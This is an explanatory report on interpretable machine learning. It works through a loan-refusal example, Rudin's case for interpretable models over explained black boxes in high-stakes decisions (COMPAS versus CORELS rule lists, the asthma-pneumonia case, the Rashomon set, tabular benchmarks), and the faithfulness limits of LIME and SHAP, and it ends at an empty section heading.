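# Interpretable machine learning and the limits of its contribution to high-stakes scientific and societal decisions

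## Models, explanations and what is expected of them

Interpretable machine learning is a field of computer science that aims to show people why a trained model produces its outputs. Much of this work is also called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Its supporters expect it to improve decisions, because a doctor or loan officer who can see why a model gave its output should know when to follow it and when to overrule it, and the person affected by the decision would then be able to object. They also expect it to improve science. A model that predicts well has presumably learned some regularity in nature, and an explanation of the model might show researchers what that regularity is. Both expectations rest on assumptions that are easy to miss when people talk about "explanation", and one small example is enough to show them.

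### A model that refuses a loan

A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account asks a bank for a loan, and an automated system turns her down. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this applicant to study how people read explanations. Her age, income and balance are *features*, the input variables of the bank's *model*. The model is a mathematical function that takes the features and returns a number, the *prediction*, which should be higher for people who are more likely to repay. A separate rule then turns the prediction into a decision. The bank lends if the number reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise.

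Suppose the function were as simple as this, with invented numbers:

score = income in thousands + 2 × balance in thousands + ½ × age

The applicant scores 50 + 8 + 16 = 74. With the threshold at 94, she is 20 points short.

A learning algorithm, rather than anyone at the bank, chose the multipliers 1, 2 and ½, using records of past borrowers. Each record lists a borrower's features and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The algorithm starts with initial multipliers, or *weights*, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Engineers then test the result on records held out of training and put it to use if it does well.

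This procedure does not search for causes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critique of the field's vocabulary, Lipton (2016) stressed that such models learn associations. The later journal version illustrates this with a classifier trained on a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The classifier may come to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on test images from the same collection.

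*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a *black box* as a model whose formula is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. Anyone can read the bank's three-weight formula, but it would become a black box if the bank kept it secret. The bank would also have a black box if it switched to a neural network, in which many small units each take a weighted sum of numbers, transform it and pass the result to the next layer. Every step is still arithmetic and an engineer can print out every weight, but hardly any single weight stands for something a loan officer would recognise. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will offend again, is a black box because it is proprietary. It can require more than 130 variables, as Rudin and colleagues note, and typing errors in them affect its output.

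Publishing a model removes secrecy but does little to make a complex model easier to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even the designers of a neural network, who have full access to the training process, may not understand how the network learned what it did. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identifies technical illiteracy as a separate obstacle. For example, a formula on a bank's website is opaque to an applicant who cannot read formulas.

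### "Why did the bank refuse me?"

If the bank uses the three-weight formula, it can explain its decision by showing the applicant the model. She scored 74 and needed 94, and she can check the sum by hand. An *interpretable model* is one simple or structured enough for a person to follow in this way. How simple it must be depends on the subject. For tables of meaningful variables like hers, Rudin and colleagues usually want a model that uses few variables, but they doubt that anyone would call an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels.

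A black box needs a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that the most popular kind in industry was by far the *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. For example, a typical applicant aged 40, with an income of $55,000 a year and $12,000 in the bank, would score 99. Our applicant scores 25 points lower than this baseline, and an attribution would put 16 of those points down to her balance, 5 to her income and 4 to her age. With a neural network, the split is much harder to compute and to interpret. A *saliency map* does a similar job for images. If the model had worked from a scan of her payslip, the map would highlight the regions where a change would most affect the output.

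A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example of Günther and colleagues, the bank suggests that the applicant raise her balance to $14,000, which brings her to exactly 94 in the invented formula. There are usually many counterfactuals. In this case, an income of $70,000 or an age of 72 would also have been enough.

If the bank asks a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for a recommendation on an applicant's file, an employee can also ask it for reasons and will get a fluent paragraph. That paragraph is another output of the model, and it may or may not describe the computation that led to the refusal. Researchers can also examine the network's internal components to try to work out which ones respond to, say, thin savings, and how they contribute to the output. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

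Most of these answers are *local*, meaning they concern one applicant. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that people want local explanations when they need a justification for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones when they are seeking bias or scientific understanding, such as the features that govern how galaxies form.

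### Three questions under one word

The applicant's "why" could mean at least three things, and an answer to one can easily seem to answer the others.

She may be asking why the model gave this output. The answer then depends only on the function. Her balance earned her 8 points, and given her age and income, she needed 28 from it. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what the model does, even if the model is a poor one.

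Or she may be asking why the world is as the model predicts. Suppose that people with low balances really do default more often. Savings may help borrowers keep up repayments after losing a job, or people with low balances may tend to have unstable work, which causes the defaults. The formula is the same in both cases, and so is every faithful explanation of it. Lipton gives a real example. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple method based on a weighted sum, and cites interpretability as a reason. One of the features is the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay, so someone can understand the model and still learn little about what makes people repay.

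Third, she may want to know whether the refusal is justified, which is judged by standards from law, policy and ethics. A faithful explanation can show that a decision is indefensible, for instance if the half-point per year of age breaks a rule against discrimination. But an explanation can also be *plausible*, meaning that it convinces the person who reads it, without being faithful. Lipton recalls evidence that admissions decisions which colleges attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warns that developers could, even without meaning to, optimise algorithms to produce explanations of the same kind.

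"Your balance was too low" can seem to answer all three questions, and it may be exactly right as an answer to the first.

### Who is asking

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use never reached the people whom the models affected. Engineers used them to debug models before release, though one financial firm did show feature attributions to its loan officers. Organisations held explanations back because they often clashed with the judgement of subject experts, some took too long to compute, and some could leak private information about the data behind the model. The interviews date from 2019 or earlier, before chatbots were common, but the gap between the stated purpose of explanations (transparency for the public) and their actual use by engineers matters for the rest of this report.

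Different users need explanations for different purposes. The engineer wants to know on which applicants the model fails, and what to fix. The loan officer, an expert user, has to decide how far to trust the model on a single application. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts users' needs by the questions they ask, and two of its categories fit the applicant well: "Why Not", meaning why she did not get the outcome she expected, and "How to be That", meaning what she could change to get it. She may also want to contest the decision. The regulator audits for fairness, safety and privacy, which requires evidence about thousands of applicants. An economist who studies default has no loan to decide and can spend days on the model, using it to learn about borrowers.

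One document will rarely serve every audience. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors may demand can conflict with the simplicity end users want. A claim that a model is "explainable" is therefore incomplete without a stated audience and purpose.

### When the stakes are high

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems from the need for explanation if their errors have no significant consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the system although it is imperfect. Rudin and colleagues exempt advertising, along with cases in which a human can check or correct the output afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. These exemptions suggest a working definition: a decision is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood and nobody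 is likely to catch and undo it in time. Bail and medical diagnosis are standard examples, and for many applicants loan decisions are also high-stakes.

The two works disagree about systems that are dangerous but well tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim count aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation. Rudin and colleagues hold that a self-driving car must be interpretable even if it is very reliable, because someone has to be able to find the reason for a crash caused by its vision system. This is a disagreement about what explanations are for. Enough testing could make them redundant if their purpose is to assure people that a system works, but not if it is to account for the failures that remain.

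An explanation improves a high-stakes decision only if it is faithful to the model, the reader understands it and acts differently because of it, and the different action is better. Scientific use has fewer conditions, but they are no easier to meet. The explanation must be true of the model, and what the model has learned must be true of the world.

### A short history

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field's roots to regression modelling, which is over 200 years old, and to the rule-based machine learning of the 1960s. Early artificial intelligence relied largely on logical rules, and a rule-based program could print the chain of inferences behind its conclusion. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), users needed more than this, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a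 sufficient explanation. Learned models then outperformed rule-based programs but did not provide a chain of inferences.

By 2016 a large literature offered ways to make models interpretable, and Lipton examined why people wanted them. He found five motives: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. He argued that all five reflect a mismatch between the goal that training optimises (accuracy on test data) and what people want from the model in use. Some methods aimed at post-hoc explanation and others at transparency, which could mean that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time (*simulatability*), that each part has an intuitive meaning (*decomposability*), or that the training procedure has provable properties (*algorithmic transparency*).

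A model can have some of these properties without the others. The loan formula has all three, but if it had ten thousand features, nobody could work through it, although the theory of its training would be as sound as before. A compact neural network might then be easier to follow. Even the meaning of a single weight depends on the other features in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can change sign when old age, infancy and weak immunity are added. Lipton concluded that "interpretability" has no single meaning and that anyone who claims it for a model should first define it.

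In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition is broad, and their account of when people need interpretability is more useful. They argue that the need arises when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. They distinguish this *incompleteness* from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure where a missile is can quantify that doubt and reason about it, whereas a bank that wants to lend fairly may be unable to list every form of unfairness it wants to avoid. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what they forgot to specify.

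They also proposed three ways to test an explanation. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives it to real users doing the real task, such as loan officers reviewing actual applications, and measures whether they do better. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks; a participant might be given an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features in a formula. It is the cheapest, and they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

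Government funding began at about the same time. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned its explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme aimed to produce more explainable models without losing much accuracy, and to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them (DARPA, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme's planners assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable, and illustrated this with a chart that Gunning and Aha label "notional".

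About 12,700 people took part in DARPA's user studies of explainable AI, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by its programme manager, Turek. They preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. The explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter.

Few others followed the example. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search the literature and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a role for people in the evaluation. Of those, 128 reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%. A keyword search will miss some studies, and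 some of the papers may not have claimed to help a human reader, but even ten times as many human studies would be only 7% of the total.

The definition of interpretability has not been settled either. In 2020, Molnar and colleagues still listed the lack of a rigorous, accepted definition among the field's open challenges. A decade after Lipton's essay, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about why a model behaves as it does be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, like other scientific claims.

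## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

If DARPA's planners were right that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, a court or hospital that insists on an interpretable model will make more mistakes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the need for this trade-off a myth. She wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

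### Rudin's argument

Her first premise is that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on properly prepared data whose features mean something on their own, such as age, income or the number of previous arrests. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The significant gains came when the team read the models, noticed faults in the data, corrected those faults and trained the models again. She also cites a credit-scoring competition that FICO held in 2018, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and she reports that the black boxes performed no better on FICO's data.

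Second, she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may reach them in a different way. In American crime data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could use race to imitate the predictions of a model that does not use it. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Her argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A partial explanation can be true without copying the model, so only experiments can show how often partial explanations are wrong.

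The third premise is about facts outside the data. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and could adjust for it, whereas a judge using a black box has to guess whether the score already reflects what she knows.

Finally, complicated inputs invite mistakes. Suppose that clerks mistype each of the 130 items behind a COMPAS score 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error on a form is then

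1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

If 1% of answers were wrong, as Rudin assumes, about 73% of forms would contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with only three items. Many of these errors would leave the score unchanged. But because the formula is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much any answer matters, and a defendant who finds a typing error cannot work out how it affected his score.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, the other three premises are good reasons to choose it. If it is less accurate, someone has to weigh them against the extra mistakes, which in medicine or criminal justice also harm people. Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

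### Three rules against a secret score

Her best-known example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their algorithm, CORELS, learns short lists of if-then rules. From court records in Broward County, Florida, it learned this list for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
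2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no rearrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. At λ = 0.005, a further rule has to reduce the training error by at least half a percentage point to offset its penalty. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates, for each unfinished list, the lowest value that any completion could reach. If this is already worse than the value of the best finished list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its completions. When no lists are left to examine, the best one found is provably optimal. This holds only for the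 training data and among lists built from the available conditions, so the list still needs to be tested on new people.

Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial. They trained CORELS on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each person was in the test set once. Its rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as a prediction of rearrest. This difference was smaller than the variation between tests. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees), did not differ significantly in accuracy either.

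About 54% of the people in the data were not charged again, so predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Both tools are about 12 percentage points more accurate than that, but are still wrong about one person in three. CORELS had an advantage because it learned from outcomes in the same county, whereas the COMPAS scores date from before those outcomes. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires than against complexity. The random forest result bears on complexity more directly, but Angelino and colleagues ran that algorithm with default settings on 13 yes-or-no features, which left it little to learn.

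Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure that helps to interpret such results. A model's *completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement that it delivers:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) ÷ (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

In Broward County, the naive guess has an error of 46% and the rule lists 33.5%. If the random forests and other flexible algorithms come close to the lowest achievable error, the rule lists are almost complete, and better predictions would require new information about defendants rather than a cleverer formula. Liang reports that simple economic models are also nearly complete in several laboratory settings, such as predicting how people value lotteries with two or three outcomes. Simple models can match complex ones because they capture all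 the predictive information in the features, which is limited in the rearrest data.

The short list also helps clarify the dispute about race. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white ones. The printed list does not use race, so its uneven errors must come from age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. The uneven errors in COMPAS may have a similar source, though the list cannot prove it. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, not that their lists are fair.

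### Asthma and pneumonia

A case from medicine supports another argument for readable models, which does not depend on their being as accurate as other models. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which could help a hospital decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. They used a *generalised additive model*, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, with some extra terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve separately and see, for example, how the risk rises with age.

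The model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma does not protect people with pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had urgently sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

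A standard accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the asthma term made the predictions more accurate. Doctors found the problem because they could read the term, and they could then remove or correct it. But they could not tell from the model why the term was negative. It would have looked the same if the reason had been that asthmatic patients came to hospital earlier in their illness. The doctors supplied the explanation from their knowledge of how hospitals work, and they looked for one because the term seemed absurd. They might well have accepted an equally misleading term that agreed with their expectations.

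Explanations of black boxes can sometimes reveal such errors too. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

### Many good models

Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer starts from the observation that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models that are almost as good as the best one:

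Rashomon set = all models f in the chosen class with loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

Here f* is the best model, the loss measures a model's errors, and ε is the extra loss people are willing to accept. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that under certain assumptions one can prove that the set contains simpler models before anyone has found them. Suppose a very good but complicated model has a simple near-copy, which makes almost the same predictions. The near-copy is only a little less accurate, and if the loss is no more than ε, it is in the set too. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is that at least one member has such a copy.

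Researchers usually cannot measure the set directly. Rudin and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from Semenova's team that the set is probably large if many different algorithms perform about equally well. This is useful, but logistic regression is one of the algorithms on their list, so the test partly checks whether a simple model does well. The argument does not cover datasets on which the algorithms perform very differently, and even where it applies, the simple model may be hard to find. The possible loss of accuracy depends on ε, and one percentage point would mean 69 more wrong predictions among the 6,907 people in Broward County.

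A large Rashomon set also has a drawback called *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences from the Florida data, it found a list with two rules. The list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It is also about as accurate as COMPAS. For a 19-year-old man with no record, the three-rule list predicts rearrest because he is young and male, but the two-rule list does not because he has no prior offences. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, only the two-rule list predicts rearrest.

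Both lists are readable, and each correctly explains its own prediction, but neither can be treated as the one explanation of why people reoffend. Rudin sees the choice between accurate models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, though she acknowledges that other researchers disagree. Her point is convincing when the experts want a model that is consistent with medical knowledge. It is less reassuring for the 19-year-old, whose prediction depends on which list somebody preferred, and who may have grounds for an appeal.

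### Newer comparisons on tables

Rudin wrote before *tabular foundation models* arrived. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Such a network uses the labelled rows in a new table as examples to predict the missing labels, without further training. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model like the one in the pneumonia study, and CatBoost is a black box that combines many decision trees.

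| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Logistic regression trails the best black box by 6 to 11 points, a serious loss. The EBM does much better, roughly equalling CatBoost on two collections and trailing TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every method on at most 1,600 rows, so these gaps may not hold for larger datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report in *TabArena* that foundation models do especially well on small datasets.

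Rudin also suspected that published comparisons exaggerate the benefits of complex models, because researchers choose favourable datasets and put little effort into tuning the simple ones. To correct such faults, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets, kept only the 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tabular data, and tried 200 alternative settings for nearly every model. They ranked the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss.

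*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results of a related leaderboard, BeyondArena. On its 98 classification datasets, a tuned linear model has an Elo rating of 918 and the leading foundation model has one of 1,405, which means the foundation model should win about 94% of direct comparisons. But as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains, Elo ignores how much lower the winner's error is. A second measure, *improvability*, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's. It averages 32% for the tuned linear model, so that model's losses are large as well as frequent.

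Averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on the second dataset, so much of the gap there came from logistic regression's linear formula.

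It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of interpretable model before giving up on them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical formula) usually performed best. For assigning a class, as in bail or lending, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would be. They did not test black boxes, but they cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on additive models as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

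On current evidence, Rudin's first premise is too optimistic if "interpretable" means a linear formula, but roughly right for additive models on many datasets. Additive models are still slightly less accurate on average than the newest black boxes. Whether a gap of 1.4 points matters depends on the decision. For a bank with 10,000 applicants, it would mean 140 more mistakes. Leaderboards use fixed datasets, so they leave out the benefit that Rudin saw in New York, where reading the models helped people repair the data. Her evidence for this benefit comes mainly from her own projects, and finding out how common it is would take experiments with teams of analysts.

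### Images, sound and text

The claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as black-box models is weakest for raw data, where a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here, but argue that interpretability takes a different form for such data and that researchers can build it into the network.

One network design adds a layer of *prototypes*, which are parts of training images that the network learns to treat as typical of a class. To identify a bird, the network compares regions of the new picture with these prototypes, matching the head and throat, for example, to those of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Rudin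 reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on.

This is real progress, but a reader learns less from the network's result than from the rule list. She can see that the network matched one throat with another, but not whether it responded to colour, texture or the background, because a neural network still computes the similarity. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, in which a person can follow the whole calculation, from partially interpretable ones, and prototype networks belong to the second group. The reports of equal accuracy also come largely from people who develop these methods.

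A bank that wants software to read applicants' letters cannot simply replace its language model with a rule list. For text and other raw data, Rudin and colleagues also recommend *disentangled* networks, in which each part represents a different concept. They list disentanglement among the field's unsolved challenges, and it is hardest when nobody has specified the concepts in advance.

### Simple in form, hard to read

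Some recent methods for tabular data come close to the accuracy of black boxes by using one as a component. For each new case, Eisenberg and colleagues' TICL³ uses the black-box model TabICLv2 to find similar cases in the training data, then fits a linear formula that applies only to that new case. Over 386 evaluations, TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

A loan applicant assessed by such a system would receive a short weighted sum that exactly reproduces the score behind her result. But another applicant would get a different formula, and the black box would have helped determine both. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the outcome. The first applicant's age, for example, might be absent from her formula but still influence which past borrowers the system treated as similar to her. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation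 Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a related method that predicts from weighted training examples. The method scored 82.9% on 55 datasets, against 83.3% for the black-box ensemble. People can inspect the weights, but a neural network again determines which examples count as similar.

A model can be hard to understand because of its size, even if it contains no hidden network. A list of 500 rules has the same form as a list of three, but hardly anyone could keep it in mind. Rudin and colleagues concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. They deny that this shows a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because interpretability means more than brevity and differs from one field to another. The reply is fair, but it makes their claim harder to test. If any model that obeys some useful constraint counts as interpretable, accurate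 interpretable models will be easy to find, and some of them will be difficult to follow.

Rudin has a better answer for individual decisions. A bank could use hundreds of rules, each sufficient to refuse an applicant, and show her only the one that applied, such as "at least four bad past trades". That reason would be short and completely faithful to the model. A regulator who wanted to check the whole system would still have to read every rule.

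### Who would sell a simple model

Rudin gives a commercial explanation for why courts still pay for COMPAS even if simple models are often good enough. A company can charge for scores that only it can calculate, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. It also has a reason to make a secret model complicated, since competitors could easily reconstruct a simple one. Moreover, errors do the company little harm. For example, a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing mistake without any effect on the company that designed the score.

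Interpretable models also take more work to build. Someone has to decide what "readable" means in a given field, and the search for a short, accurate model can be computationally hard. Billa and colleagues found that methods that aim for very compact models take significantly longer to train. Rudin considers the extra work small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting, but she admits that many organisations have nobody with the necessary training.

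Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their scores. In Lipton's example, borrowers do this by requesting higher credit limits to improve their debt ratio. Rudin replies that a score is badly designed if people can improve it without becoming better borrowers, and that publishing it would push its makers to fix it. This argument works for lending, where the bank wants applicants to become more creditworthy, but is less persuasive for fraud detection, where criminals will adapt to any rule they can read.

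Rudin proposes two laws. The stricter one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Regulators would find it hard to establish that no such model exists, because results vary so much between datasets. The milder law would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. A court or bank would then know how much accuracy it gains from the black box on its own data, which it could not learn from benchmark averages.

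## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A bank that keeps its black-box model for its accuracy has to rely on post-hoc explanations, which are of little use unless they are true of the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

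This definition still doesn't settle what "accurately" means, as Rudin's example of race and rearrest shows. A rule that uses race to approximate a model based on age and criminal history may agree with the model most of the time. The rule helps someone who only wants to forecast the model's outputs, but it would badly mislead a judge who wants to know whether the model uses race. Rudin suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe how the outputs vary between people rather than how the model computes them.

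Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, go further than observing such trends by feeding altered inputs to the model and recording how its output changes.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a simple model around a single case. For a loan application, it works as follows:

1. Make several hundred altered copies of the application. In each copy, some features keep their values and the others take substitute values.
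2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that keep more of the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes the fourth step as a search for the weights φ that minimise

Σ closeness(z) × (model output for z − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φₙzₙ)² + a penalty on large weights

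Here z stands for one altered copy, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if it does not.

If the black box behaves almost like a weighted sum near the applicant, LIME describes it well. If it does not, LIME still returns a weight for each feature, but these weights average over different kinds of behaviour. They also depend on settings that the reader of the explanation rarely sees, such as how quickly a sample's influence falls with its distance from the applicant and what replaces a removed feature. Delaunay, who explains text models, normally deletes the word. Replacing it with a mask symbol would preserve the positions of the other words, but some of his models were trained without that symbol.

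### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a game's winnings among players who earned them together. SHAP treats the model's features as the players and divides the prediction among them.

Let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the features in the set S. With n features, the score of feature i is

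φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when one learns feature i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that feature i brings, over all orders in which someone could reveal the features one at a time.

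In the three-weight loan formula, the order makes no difference because each feature always adds the same amount. With the typical applicant's values as the averages, SHAP therefore returns the earlier split of 16, 5 and 4 points. With a more complicated model, the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets, because thirty features form more than a billion of them. One common version, KernelSHAP, does this with the same kind of regression as LIME but different weights.

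Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features has a certain set of desirable properties. But this uniqueness holds only for a fixed v, and v depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. The model needs a value for every feature, so absent ones must be filled in somehow. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three conventions for doing this. The *marginal* convention uses values from other people in the data, regardless of what is known about this person. The *conditional* convention averages over people who share the known values. The third uses one fixed reference value for each absent feature.

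The choice of convention can decide whether a feature receives any credit. A model might return 1 for people with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, ignoring whether they own a home. In the data, half the people have high incomes, and exactly the same people own homes. A homeowner with a high income gets a prediction of 1, which is ½ above the average. Under the marginal convention, income receives the whole ½. Under the conditional convention, learning that she owns a home reveals her income, so SHAP gives ¼ to income and ¼ to home ownership, even though the model doesn't use the latter. Conditional scores could credit race in the same way in a model that does not use it.

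The marginal convention avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on renters with high incomes, who do not exist in the data. A complex model may produce strange outputs for inputs unlike those it was trained on. Günther and colleagues note that the standard SHAP software uses the marginal convention.

### When the feature that matters scores zero

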